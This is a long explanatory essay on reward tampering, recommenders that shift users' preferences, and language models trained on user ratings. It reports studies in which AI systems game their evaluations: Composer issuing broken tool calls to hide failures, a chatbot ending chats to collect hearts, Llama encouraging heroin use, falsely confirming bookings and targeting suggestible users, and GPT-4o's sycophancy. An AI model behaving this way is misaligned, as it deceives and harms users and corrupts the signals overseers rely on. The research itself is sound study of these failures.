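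Other problems appear outside a small grid. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent has to predict feedback that nobody gave. It can learn to do this if real and imagined feedback arise in the same way, but the predictions can take a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a real correction if it judges the correction uninformative. Although it can't gain by pushing people towards one answer, it may still have a strong incentive to get their answer. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

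In *direct learning*, the agent treats whatever people tell it as evidence about one fixed, intended goal. The designer has to specify how probable each piece of feedback is under each possible goal, including feedback the agent has tampered with. In one example, an agent can consult an expert or a "fool" who is happy with anything. With the right probabilities, the agent learns nothing from the fool's approval. If the designer assumes both are equally credible, the agent may ask both and average their answers.

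A third approach changes how the agent collects feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) has the supervisor judge an action chosen separately from the one the agent takes. If the agent's action corrupts the supervisor's judgment, the corruption affects the score of some other action, so the agent does not learn to repeat the one that caused it. This removes the reward for tampering without having to predict what an uncorrupted supervisor would have said.

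Adding a correction to the goal after each action can also make a riggable process unriggable. Suppose the mother will certainly say "banker", the father is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", and the default is to ask the mother. If the child asks the father and hears "banker", its corrected goal is 1.5 times banking minus 0.5 times medicine. The average over the father's two possible answers now matches the default goal, but the child who hears "banker" is penalized for medical success, which neither parent recommended.

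An agent that cannot influence which goal it pursues may still be able to influence the records used to score it. Armstrong notes that Everitt and Hutter's framework separates data, which inform the agent about its reward function, from states, which the function scores. A lender whose fixed goal is to maximise recorded repayments has nothing to learn about that goal, so its learning process is trivially uninfluenceable, but it can still raise its score by refinancing bad loans so that they are recorded as repaid.

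### Goals that people can change later

Uninfluenceable learning requires a designer to specify a great deal in advance. In the career example, the designer has to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough that a recording of the mother's voice doesn't count. Designers would often prefer to correct a system after seeing how it behaves, but Armstrong and colleagues write that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable".

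The remark holds in simple cases. Suppose the child has settled on banking, and the mother will phone next week. There is a 50% chance she will have changed her mind, in which case the child has to switch to medicine. The child can expect a reward of 5.5 if it answers and 10 if it turns the phone off. The average goal depends on what the child does, so the process is riggable.

There are exceptions. If the mother can always get through and nothing the child does affects her decision, the average goal is the same whatever the child does. The process is then still unriggable, even though she modified it while it was running. But this has to be true of every action open to the child, including arguing with her and telling her only about the worst days of the doctors it knows. A system that talks to the people who correct it will seldom meet that condition, so "almost certainly" seems about right.

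But a riggable process does harm only if the agent exploits it, and Everitt and colleagues describe agents that have no incentive to. These agents evaluate each plan with their current reward function, and plan as if it will never change. A child who plans this way and wants to be a banker ignores the possibility that the phone call could change its goal, so it sees no benefit in turning the phone off. If the mother calls and says "doctor", the child starts pursuing that goal instead. The result assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world.

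But such a child has no reason to keep the phone charged either, and might accidentally cut off the mother's corrections. A child who anticipated the change but still judged plans by their present goal would turn the phone off to protect their plan to become a banker.

All of these designs are easier to defend if people have settled views that the agent can discover or accidentally damage. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops that assumption. In its model, each action can change the person's reward function as well as the state of the world, and existing alignment methods may then systematically reward questionable influence. The counterfactual remedy keeps the agent from benefiting from such influence, but it can also discard changes of mind that people would endorse. For example, after an evening discussing medicine with her child, a mother may give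 better advice than she would have given that morning. A child bound by what she would have said that morning would have to ignore it, unless the designer had included the conversation in the default.

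## Recommender systems that change the users who rate them

A recommender system picks a few items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse, such as news stories or videos, and learns from what the user clicks, watches or rates. Its users are both the population it learns about and the evaluators of its recommendations, because the system uses their clicks to judge whether a recommendation was good. The employer in the hiring study could interview more theatre graduates without changing the rubric its hiring teams used, but a news site that shows a reader more opera reviews may change how she responds to the next one.

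Suppose a site has never shown Maria anything about opera. It shows her one opera review in place of a football story she would probably have clicked, which is exploration in the ordinary sense. She clicks, so the site shows her ten more reviews, and by the end she is reading half of them. Her clicks would look the same whether she had liked opera all along and needed a few tries to find a critic she enjoys, or the reviews had given her a new taste for it.

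An experiment would help only partly. The site could show ten opera reviews to 1,000 readers and none to another 1,000, then offer both groups the same front page. If 12% of the first group and 8% of the second click on the opera story, the reviews raised the click rate by about 4 percentage points. This result would not show whether the reviews gave those extra readers a new interest in opera or made them aware of one they already had.

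### Shifts that a system causes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. Snow changes the inputs to a crash-prediction model trained in summer, but that shift is not auto-induced, because the model did not cause the snow. A recommender can cause an auto-induced shift by changing who its users are, as when inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. It can also cause one by changing what a given user wants to read.

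Some systems are meant to cause shifts of this kind. A collision-warning system predicts a crash, the driver brakes, and the crash does not happen. The warning makes its own prediction false and changes the data the system will see, but this serves the goal of reducing collisions. A news site that makes its readers more predictable also changes its data, but Krueger and colleagues object to this change because the site's task was to predict the interests of the readers it already had.

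They distinguish three claims that people often confuse when saying that a system has an incentive. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than by chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, any classifier would score better if it memorised its test set, so that incentive is always present. Designers hide it by keeping the test set out of training.

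A recommender's accuracy would rise if hard-to-predict users left, so it has an incentive to drive them away. The incentive stays hidden from a learner that treats each click as a separate prediction, because its training doesn't link today's recommendations to next month's users. If the designer changes the training method to reveal that link, the learner may start driving users away, even though its score is calculated as before. It may also fail to drive them away, perhaps because it can't predict which stories would make them leave. A platform that sees no sign of the behaviour therefore can't conclude that the incentive is hidden.

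### Two tests with a shortcut

Krueger and colleagues built two tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. Each has an intended way to do well and a shortcut that works by changing the learner's future inputs. A learner that takes the shortcut fails.

In the first test, the learner guesses two random numbers each round, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But whenever the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other is exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per round. If the learner instead keeps guessing slightly more than 0.5 for one number and zero for the other, its average loss on the one rises to about 1.25, but its loss on the other is zero from the next round on.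 The total falls from 2 to about 1.25 because the other number has become easier to guess, although the learner has become worse at predicting one number and no better at predicting the other.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by half a point in the present round and raises it by a full point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The designer instructs the learner to maximise only the present round's reward, for which defecting is always better, so a learner that follows this objective defects and passes the test. Defecting passes even though it earns less on average, because a learner that ignores the future has no incentive to alter its future inputs, and cooperation shows that the learner has found one.

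Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. At fixed intervals, it compares their latest scores, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The learners often failed when the population was large and the intervals were short. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate, and short intervals give the method more chances to copy it.

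Each learner still adjusted itself using only the present round. Learners were selected by their scores in the last round of an interval, and those scores depended partly on what they had done earlier.

Learners failed even when the method compared them after every round, so that the interval contained no earlier rounds to reward. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between a learner's current and previous actions. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it scores 0, while a habitual defector scores −½. A cooperator that switches to defecting scores ½ once, and the method copies it. From the next round on, it scores −½ and falls behind the others.

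Separate experiments tested the two explanations. Under a different outer method, the learners cooperated when they were rewarded for their total over several rounds, but not when the interval was one round. Q-learning, without any population or selection, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs even though it was set to give future rewards no weight. This happened only when it began with a particular starting position and one invented memory of a bad result from defecting. The result is fragile, but it shows that giving future rewards no weight does not guarantee a short-sighted learner.

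Their remedy, *context swapping*, runs as many copies of the game as there are learners and moves every learner to the next copy after each round. If there are 100 learners and they are compared every ten rounds, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison. A learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the next learner to arrive, a competitor, gets the full point. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary learners. The exception was a population of ten learners compared after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

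### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type come back more often the more they like the top article. Seeing any article also makes that type of user slightly more interested in its topic. In this simulation, the site therefore cannot test a type of user's interest in a topic without increasing it.

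Twenty small neural network recommenders each learned to predict clicks on its own copy of the site, with and without population-based training. Accuracy rose faster with population-based training. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more in total. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

The researchers built user drift into this simulation, so it happens under every recommender. They found that selecting recommenders for accuracy increases it. More accurate recommenders might cause more drift simply because people come back to a site that suits them, so the researchers also compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those from population-based training caused more drift than the others, and at low accuracy they caused less. The results were similar under other settings as long as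 the user types were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

Context swapping did not work here. In the two tests, the best behaviour is the same in every copy, so a learner loses nothing by moving. But the copies of the news site start with identical users and drift apart, so one may soon have mostly sports readers and another mostly readers of political news. A recommender that moves at every step has to predict clicks for users whom other recommenders have shaped, so what it learned on the last site may be wrong on the next. Swapping made recommenders without population-based training learn more slowly, and it did not noticeably reduce the drift for those with it. Swapping also assumes that the copies do not affect each other, which would be a problem on a real platform because users send each other stories.

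Population-based training finds the shift through selection, but reinforcement learning can search for it directly if the recommender is rewarded for total clicks over many visits. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the result *user tampering*. In their simulation of political news, the recommender learned to polarise users with its early recommendations because polarised users clicked more reliably on later stories that suited their views.

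In 2022, Micah Carroll and three colleagues proposed a way to limit such *induced preference shifts*. A designer trains a model of users on their past behaviour, uses it to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences, and penalises the recommender for changes outside a range considered safe. The safe range might be the changes that would have happened without the recommender. In their simulations, recommenders with the penalty avoided manipulating users and still held their attention. The method depends on predicting how people's preferences would change under a recommender they have never used, and in a simulation, researchers can check that prediction only against users whose behaviour they programmed.

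### What researchers have seen in real users

The recommender experiments above involved no real people, but Krueger and colleagues based the rules of their news site on research with people. Pennycook and colleagues, whom they cite, found that a single exposure to a false news story made people more likely to believe it, unless it was wildly implausible. But believing a story is different from wanting to read more like it, so the rule that every exposure increases interest goes beyond this evidence.

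Flaxman and Goel studied 50,000 internet users in the United States and found that use of social media and search engines was associated with both more exposure to opposing views and greater ideological distance between users. This is a correlation, and people with strong views may use social media more. Nguyen and colleagues found that the range of items a recommender offered its users narrowed over time, but this would also happen if the system were gradually learning fixed tastes.

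None of these studies shows a recommender changing people's tastes because the change raised its score. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) distinguish shifts that a model causes from shifts that would have happened without it, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients. They add that the effects of a feedback loop may become visible only after a system has been in use for some time. The two kinds of shift can't be told apart using a few weeks of clicks from one version of a site.

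A platform could test whether an outer loop that selects recommenders for accuracy changes what people pick. It could randomly assign users to two recommenders that differ only in whether the loop selects them, then some months later offer both groups the same menu, chosen by neither recommender. If the groups chose differently, the loop would have changed their choices. A firm that tries out models on its users and keeps whichever scores best already runs much the same loop by hand.

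### Measuring how far a firm can steer

*Performative power* measures how much a firm could change its users' behaviour, whether or not it tries to. Hardt and colleagues define it as

P = max over f of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], summed over the N users u.

Here f is any action the firm could take, such as a new ranking rule, z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the same user would do after the action, and dist is the distance between the two. Suppose 100 viewers each watch 30 minutes of politics a day, and a new ranking would lead half of them to watch 50 minutes and the other half 10. The average would still be 30 minutes, but each viewer's time would change by 20 minutes, so the firm's power is at least 20 minutes. It is larger if some other ranking would change viewing times more on average.

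This definition gives an explicit limit on what a firm can gain by steering. If L is the most that the loss can change when a user's data move by one unit, a model fitted to present data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the lowest the firm could reach. If L is 1 and the firm's power P is 0.01, steering can reduce that risk by at most 0.04 compared with ordinary learning. Power also grows with personalisation. In the paper's model of people who adapt to a classifier, a single cutoff moves mainly those close to it, while a rule made for each person can move everyone as far as they are willing to go.

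In a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression to a base of about 0.0233. This is an increase of 21%, or about 5 extra clicks per 1,000 searches. The figure is a lower bound on the search engine's power over what people click, because the engine could do more than swap two items. The bound assumes that the advertisements one person sees don't affect what other people click.

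This evidence records what real users click at the moment, but it does not show that their tastes changed. To measure power over tastes, z(u) would have to record what people choose later from a menu that the firm did not arrange. As Hardt and colleagues stress, a large value of P would not show harm either. A good collision-warning system, for example, has a lot of power over drivers.

### Changing users makes them harder to learn about

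*Performative Learning Theory*, by Rodemann and colleagues, quantifies this trade-off with an upper bound on how much worse a model can do on the whole population than on the sample it learned from. One part of the bound comes from chance in drawing the sample and shrinks as the sample grows. Another part depends on m/n, the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to the predictions. A larger sample does not reduce this part if the share stays the same, so if 3% of users respond, it is as large for a million users as for a thousand.

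The researchers illustrate their bound with German labour market records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them, or 3%, had a change in at least one feature the model uses. With 95% confidence, the model's error on the population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.30, of which 0.01 came from chance in sampling and 0.29 from people's responses. The error is measured as logarithmic loss, on which a 50:50 forecast for everybody scores 0.69, so the guarantee is weak. The bound is a worst case, not a measured error, and the researchers offer it only as an illustration because such records rarely include the predictions officials actually used.

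Retraining on people who have already responded loosens the guarantee further, in some cases exponentially with the number of rounds. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend launching the model fitted before anyone responded, and using the later data to estimate how strongly people respond. A news site could follow this advice when it opens in a new country, but it would struggle to keep the same model for ten years, because its readers' interests would change even if the site had no effect on them.

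### Which preferences should count

People also change through age, friends and experience. If the standard is what users want, someone has to decide whether that means what they wanted before they used the system, what they want now, or what they will want later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* concludes that no definition of the standard settles this without a value judgment. In one of its examples, Alice asks an assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger, and the assistant has to choose which request to follow.

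In another example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. He hates them at first and rates the experience −100, but once converted he rates each further one +100. If the system adds up the ratings as Bob gives them, the total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so it does best by converting him if it has three or more steps. Bob would now want the system never to do this, but after being converted he would want it always to.

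Most readers will trust the earlier Bob. But suppose the system shows exercise videos to a man who dreads them and later comes to love them. Many people would side with the later man, even though all the numbers can stay the same. The calculation alone therefore can't determine which set of preferences should be the standard.

The paper compares eight ways of choosing:

| Whose judgment counts | What this permits or forbids |
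|---|---|
| The user at each moment (real-time reward) | Permits converting Bob if his later enjoyment outweighs his first dislike |
| The user at the end (final reward) | Permits any influence that the user ends up approving of, however it came about |
| The user at the start (initial reward) | Gives no credit for winning the user over, but holds people to views they may outgrow |
| The user as they would have become without the system (natural shifts reward) | Allows for ordinary changes of mind, but gives no credit for improvements that the system brings about |
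| The user at each moment, with their preferences developing exactly as they would have without the system (constrained real-time reward) | Forbids all influence on preferences, and often leaves the system with nothing to do |
| The user now, ignoring all later steps (myopic reward) | Prevents slow campaigns of persuasion, but permits clickbait |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct (privileged reward) | Permits whatever serves those preferences, and leaves the designer to justify them |
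| Every set of preferences the user could come to have (ParetoUD) | Forbids any policy that one of these possible selves would find worse than inaction |

Judging a system by the user's starting preferences seems the safest choice because it removes the incentive to change the user's preferences, though the system can still change them as a side effect. Suppose Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his ambition will urge him into poetry and keep him there while he is miserable. Judging by the preferences he would have had without the system gives the same result, because he would still have wanted to be a poet. The penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 is an approach of this kind.

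Short-sighted systems have the opposite weakness. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces the reader's trust in the site, and a system that counts only today's clicks doesn't account for that loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to change users and benefit from the change. The paper proves this for a simple setting in which a user can switch permanently from one set of preferences to another. If the best long-run average rating after the switch is higher than any available without it, a system that maximises ratings as they come in will cause the switch once its horizon is long enough. Neither a short nor a long horizon removes every incentive to influence people, and the tests by Krueger and colleagues show that a system may not act on the short horizon its designer specified.

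ParetoUD, the most cautious proposal, considers only policies that every possible version of the user finds at least as good as having the system do nothing. Among these, it chooses a policy to which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. It would approve a tutor whom the student welcomes both before and after the lessons. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies. The paper suggests that when this happens, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

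Several of these rules also need to define what counts as doing nothing. For a chatbot, that might mean staying silent, but a news site has to put its stories in some order, and even listing the newest first influences what people come to like.

### Replies to the objection

The paper does not conclude that the problem is hopeless. Parents, teachers and friends constantly influence people's preferences, and they often help in ways that others find acceptable without a theory of which self should have authority. A system might do the same, even if nobody can define the best possible behaviour. The paper's examples are also tiny, so they prove that each rule can fail but don't show that it often does.

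Another reply is to ask people how they want to change. Maria may be glad to acquire a taste for opera but not a habit of reading angry political stories at midnight. The paper's model cannot directly represent such wishes, because its reward functions score events, not changes in preferences. The paper suggests adding preferences about these changes. This would help with changes that people can foresee, but Bob, once converted, might also come to approve of how he was converted, so we would still have to decide whether to ask him before or after the conversion.

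Krueger and colleagues aim only to remove a system's incentive to change preferences, without giving it an incentive to preserve them. A good argument on the site could still change a reader's mind, but the site would not have chosen that argument to make her more predictable. This avoids deciding which preferences are best. However, it requires a method of hiding the incentive that works outside the simple tests, and context swapping did not work there.

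A site can also detect that its readers' standards have changed without knowing which standards are right. Suppose its model predicted 40% of clicks correctly last year and its new model predicts 60%. The site can run last year's model, unchanged, on this year's readers. If the old model now gets 55% right, most of the gain comes from readers having become easier to predict. A randomly chosen group who used the site without the recommender would show how much of that change would have happened anyway. If the old model gets only 42% right on that group, the recommender accounts for most of the change. The site could then no longer claim that the whole rise from 40% to 60% came from knowing its readers better, even if they all prefer their current tastes.

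## Language models trained on their users' ratings

A language model writes the replies that its users rate, so it has more ways to influence the ratings than a news recommender, which picks from stories that other people wrote. Developers first train the model to predict text and imitate good answers, and then to write replies that people prefer, usually by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In RLHF, people compare two replies to the same prompt, a second model called the *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

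The usual reward model gives each reply a number, R, and estimates the probability that a person will choose reply 1 over reply 2 as

exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)].

If the two rewards are 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until the probabilities fit the choices people made.

A thumbs-up button collects ratings without paid raters, but each rating judges a single reply instead of comparing two. The developer can train a reward model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up, or skip the reward model and make replies like the approved ones more likely. Either way, users can rate only what the model wrote. Each reply also affects what the user says next, whether they stay, and whether they rate anything.

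### Choosing which replies people compare

When a developer pays for comparisons, the learner can use its influence over the data to explore. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that a comparison is most informative when the replies differ a lot and the outcome is not close to certain. In the standard model, the information grows with p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person picks the first reply. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%.

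*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that collects ratings where variants of a reward model disagree. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 replies, which make 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 variants, which start from different random weights and learn from the same choices. For every pair, each variant estimates p, the probability that the rater will prefer the first reply, and the pair with the most varied estimates is sent to a rater. If half of the variants estimate 90% and half 10%, the variance is 0.16, and the rater's choice will help to show which half is wrong. If they all estimate 50%, the variance is zero.

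In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of replies was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

The method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance that ordinary RLHF reached with 200,000. But ordinary RLHF collected all its choices on replies from the original model, while the new method updated both models after every 64 prompts. The tenfold reduction therefore comes from frequent updating as well as from how the method picks pairs. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, but they extrapolated this figure from fitted curves.

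A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, made these choices in place of people and also graded the finished models. The reward model stayed fixed, so the method can't have gained by changing it. However, a method that learns the reward model's preferences faster may also learn its errors faster, and both would raise the method's score on this test.

Researchers disagree about which pairs are best. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared selection rules on the same prompts and got the best results from pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Their data matched or beat data from fixed rules with as little as one-sixth of the annotations, though a language model judged the responses. Pairs with a clear gap may give a language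 model plainer examples to learn from, but that doesn't explain why they were also better for training reward models.

### Three ways to raise a rating

Suppose users approve of 60% of the replies from a travel assistant's old model and 70% of those from its new one. The new model may make better bookings and so serve users' preferences better. It may tell users that failed bookings succeeded, which exploits a fixed weakness in their ratings because they can't see the booking system. Or months of use may have made users easier to please, which means the people judging the replies have changed.

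The company can't distinguish these effects from the ratings alone. It could also show the new model's replies to people who have never used the model, and give some of them the booking records.

| What raised the approval rate | Regular users | New users | New users with the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better bookings | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Hidden failures | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Users who are easier to please | 70% | 60% | 60% |

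The comparison is fair only if the company decides at random who becomes a regular user. Otherwise, the people who disliked the assistant may have left. Of the three effects, only changing the judge is evaluator shaping, because hiding failures misleads the judge without changing the judge's standards.

### Hearts and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with users of Meta's chatbot, who can react to a reply with a heart. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of the chatbot, giving the heart reward no weight, a moderate weight or a large weight. Users then received one of the three at random, with at least a million prompts for each.

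The large weight raised the rate of hearts by 28%, from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies. It also raised the share of replies containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so a reply with "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The chatbot had learned to end conversations, sometimes when the user plainly hadn't finished.

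By saying goodbye more often, the chatbot exploited a habit that users already had, but this probably accounts for little of the gain. If replies with "bye" still got twice as many hearts, their larger share would raise the overall rate of hearts by only about 2%. The more visible change was a warmer and more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came in emotional conversations such as companionship and role-play. Some users may have preferred that tone. But the score from the helpfulness reward model, which was trained on expert annotations, fell by 16%, so the chatbot had become less helpful by the experts' standard even as users gave it more hearts.

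Nothing in the experiment shows that users changed. Before this training, Han and colleagues had found that their reward model's scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the change in live hearts. This is consistent with users' standards staying the same, but the correlation would also hold if users had become more generous to every version by the same amount.

### Work that never got a score

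A model can also influence which of its replies receive a rating. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses as often as every five hours. Composer edits code by issuing commands called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

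If Composer would fail 30 of 100 tasks but makes a broken call on each of them, those failures are left out of the score and its record is a perfect 70 out of 70. An active learner that never tested its model on hard scans would leave out failures in the same way. This is evaluator shaping because it changes the set of cases on which the model is judged, even though it doesn't change the users' judgment or deceive them. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

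Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. A clarifying question is useful exploration if the request is ambiguous and the answer will affect the code, but here the questions had become a way to avoid a bad score. The company noticed the problem because the rate of edits kept falling, and it changed the reward.

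Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes cheating easier to catch, since people who need working code will complain when they don't get it. That is plausible for code that fails to run, but users are less likely to complain about a bad reply that they like.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied that case with simulated users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, in four settings. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these settings.

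| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to a problem such as gambling or drug use | Encourage it, as when it advised a chef with a history of heroin use to take "a small hit" |
| Booking | Asks for a booking that fails because of an error only the model can see | Claim success, discourage the booking or ignore the error |
| Advice | Is unsure about doing something harmful | Play down the danger, as when it told a transplant patient that missing a dose wouldn't matter much |
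| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their own views | Agree strongly, even with support for political violence |

In three settings, a second copy of Llama played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini did this in the advice setting, where Llama was not realistic enough. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies like the good examples more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. The retrained model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

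Before training, the model behaved well except in some replies in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme, although the method explores only through random variation in the model's replies. When the researchers gave trained models a private space to reason in, some of what they wrote there looked like deliberate manipulation. More often, the models justified whatever training had rewarded.

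Williams and colleagues regard this behavior as exploiting a weakness in the rater, because the instructions for rating stayed fixed. The model came closest to changing the rater in the advice setting. If it persuaded a simulated user to take the harmful step, the user had a good experience and could rate later replies more highly. The user would still have rated any given conversation the same way, even though the model had changed what the user did and felt.

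### Finding two users in a hundred

Most people who ask for help with an addiction probably don't want encouragement to continue. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model also saw notes about each user, which described the 2% as easily led by the chatbot and the rest as independent. It learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and appropriate advice to the rest.

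In one comparison, the same restaurant owner asked for help with his temper, and only the notes on his character differed. The model suggested exploring the causes of his anger when the notes described him as open to feedback, but told him to shout at his staff and family more often when they described him as suggestible.

Even a small group can be enough. Suppose the 2% rate harmful encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, while everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone honest advice earns an average rating of 8.88, and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns 3.12. Giving each group the response it prefers earns 9. Training can teach the model to do this if the groups are easy to distinguish, but a developer watching the average would see it rise by only 0.12 from the honest-advice level.

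In follow-up experiments, half of the users rewarded harm, and the clues to which users did so were less direct. The model learned to use a favourite colour, red or blue, as a clue even faster than it learned to use notes about gullibility. When the users' opening messages differed only subtly, or not at all, it used their second messages but made more mistakes. About 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20% of its conversations with other users.

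These experiments don't show that subtle clues would be enough to identify vulnerable users when they are only 2% of all users. With the ratings in the example, encouragement raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to reward it. If the two groups are the same size, a slight clue can raise that probability above one half, but if vulnerable users are 2% of the total, the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else.

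### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, it reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, though it did improve the model's results on standard tests.

One of these tests measures sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear. The model answers a quiz question, then answers it again with a hint that the user doubts the correct answer. The original model's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points after the hint. The model that targeted 2% of users lost 30 points, so the test barely distinguished it from the original. A therapy model with added safety data lost only 1 point, so it looked far less sycophantic than the original, but it still encouraged harmful behaviour.

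The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale, as well as using the rejected conversations as negative examples. These filters often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently the best. In the therapy and politics settings, the conversations that passed the filter were mostly acceptable, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones.

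In the booking setting, a filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking. For example, it suggested to someone who wanted a film festival pass that reading so many subtitles would be tiring. The filter was given the error message and instructed to treat hiding errors as deception, but it often let such replies through. A user who was falsely told that a booking had succeeded might eventually discover that it was missing, but would have little reason to suspect the advice about subtitles.

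### What simulated users leave open

The researchers designed the experiments to give the model both an opportunity to behave badly and a reward for doing so. The booking tool always failed, and harmful decisions always went well at first. The experiments therefore show what training can do when users rate replies this way, but not how many people do so or how often a real chatbot would find such people. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, but this depends on the model being able to recognise those vulnerable users.

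The simulated users also gave their ratings within one or two turns. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. Simulated users have no time to form a habit or change their views in two turns, so the study can't test whether long use changes what people reward.

Tests on real people would be expensive and, in settings like these, hard to justify ethically. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that similar effects occur with human annotators in less dangerous tasks. Annotators may be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, whereas a chatbot with memory has a good deal of information about its users.

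### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A case with real users occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

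The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the same scores put the flattering reply ahead, 0.72 to 0.68.

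OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, may each have contributed to the effect. Its account makes user feedback a likely cause, but it published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, so the account doesn't establish how much feedback contributed.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead because of the favourable results. Those results included thumbs ratings, which had also helped train the model, so users' preference for agreement could raise its score in both training and testing. The model more likely exploited an existing weakness in users' judgement than changed that judgement, since the trial users liked it before the general release.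 The update may also have served some of them better in other ways, which the overall ratings would not reveal.

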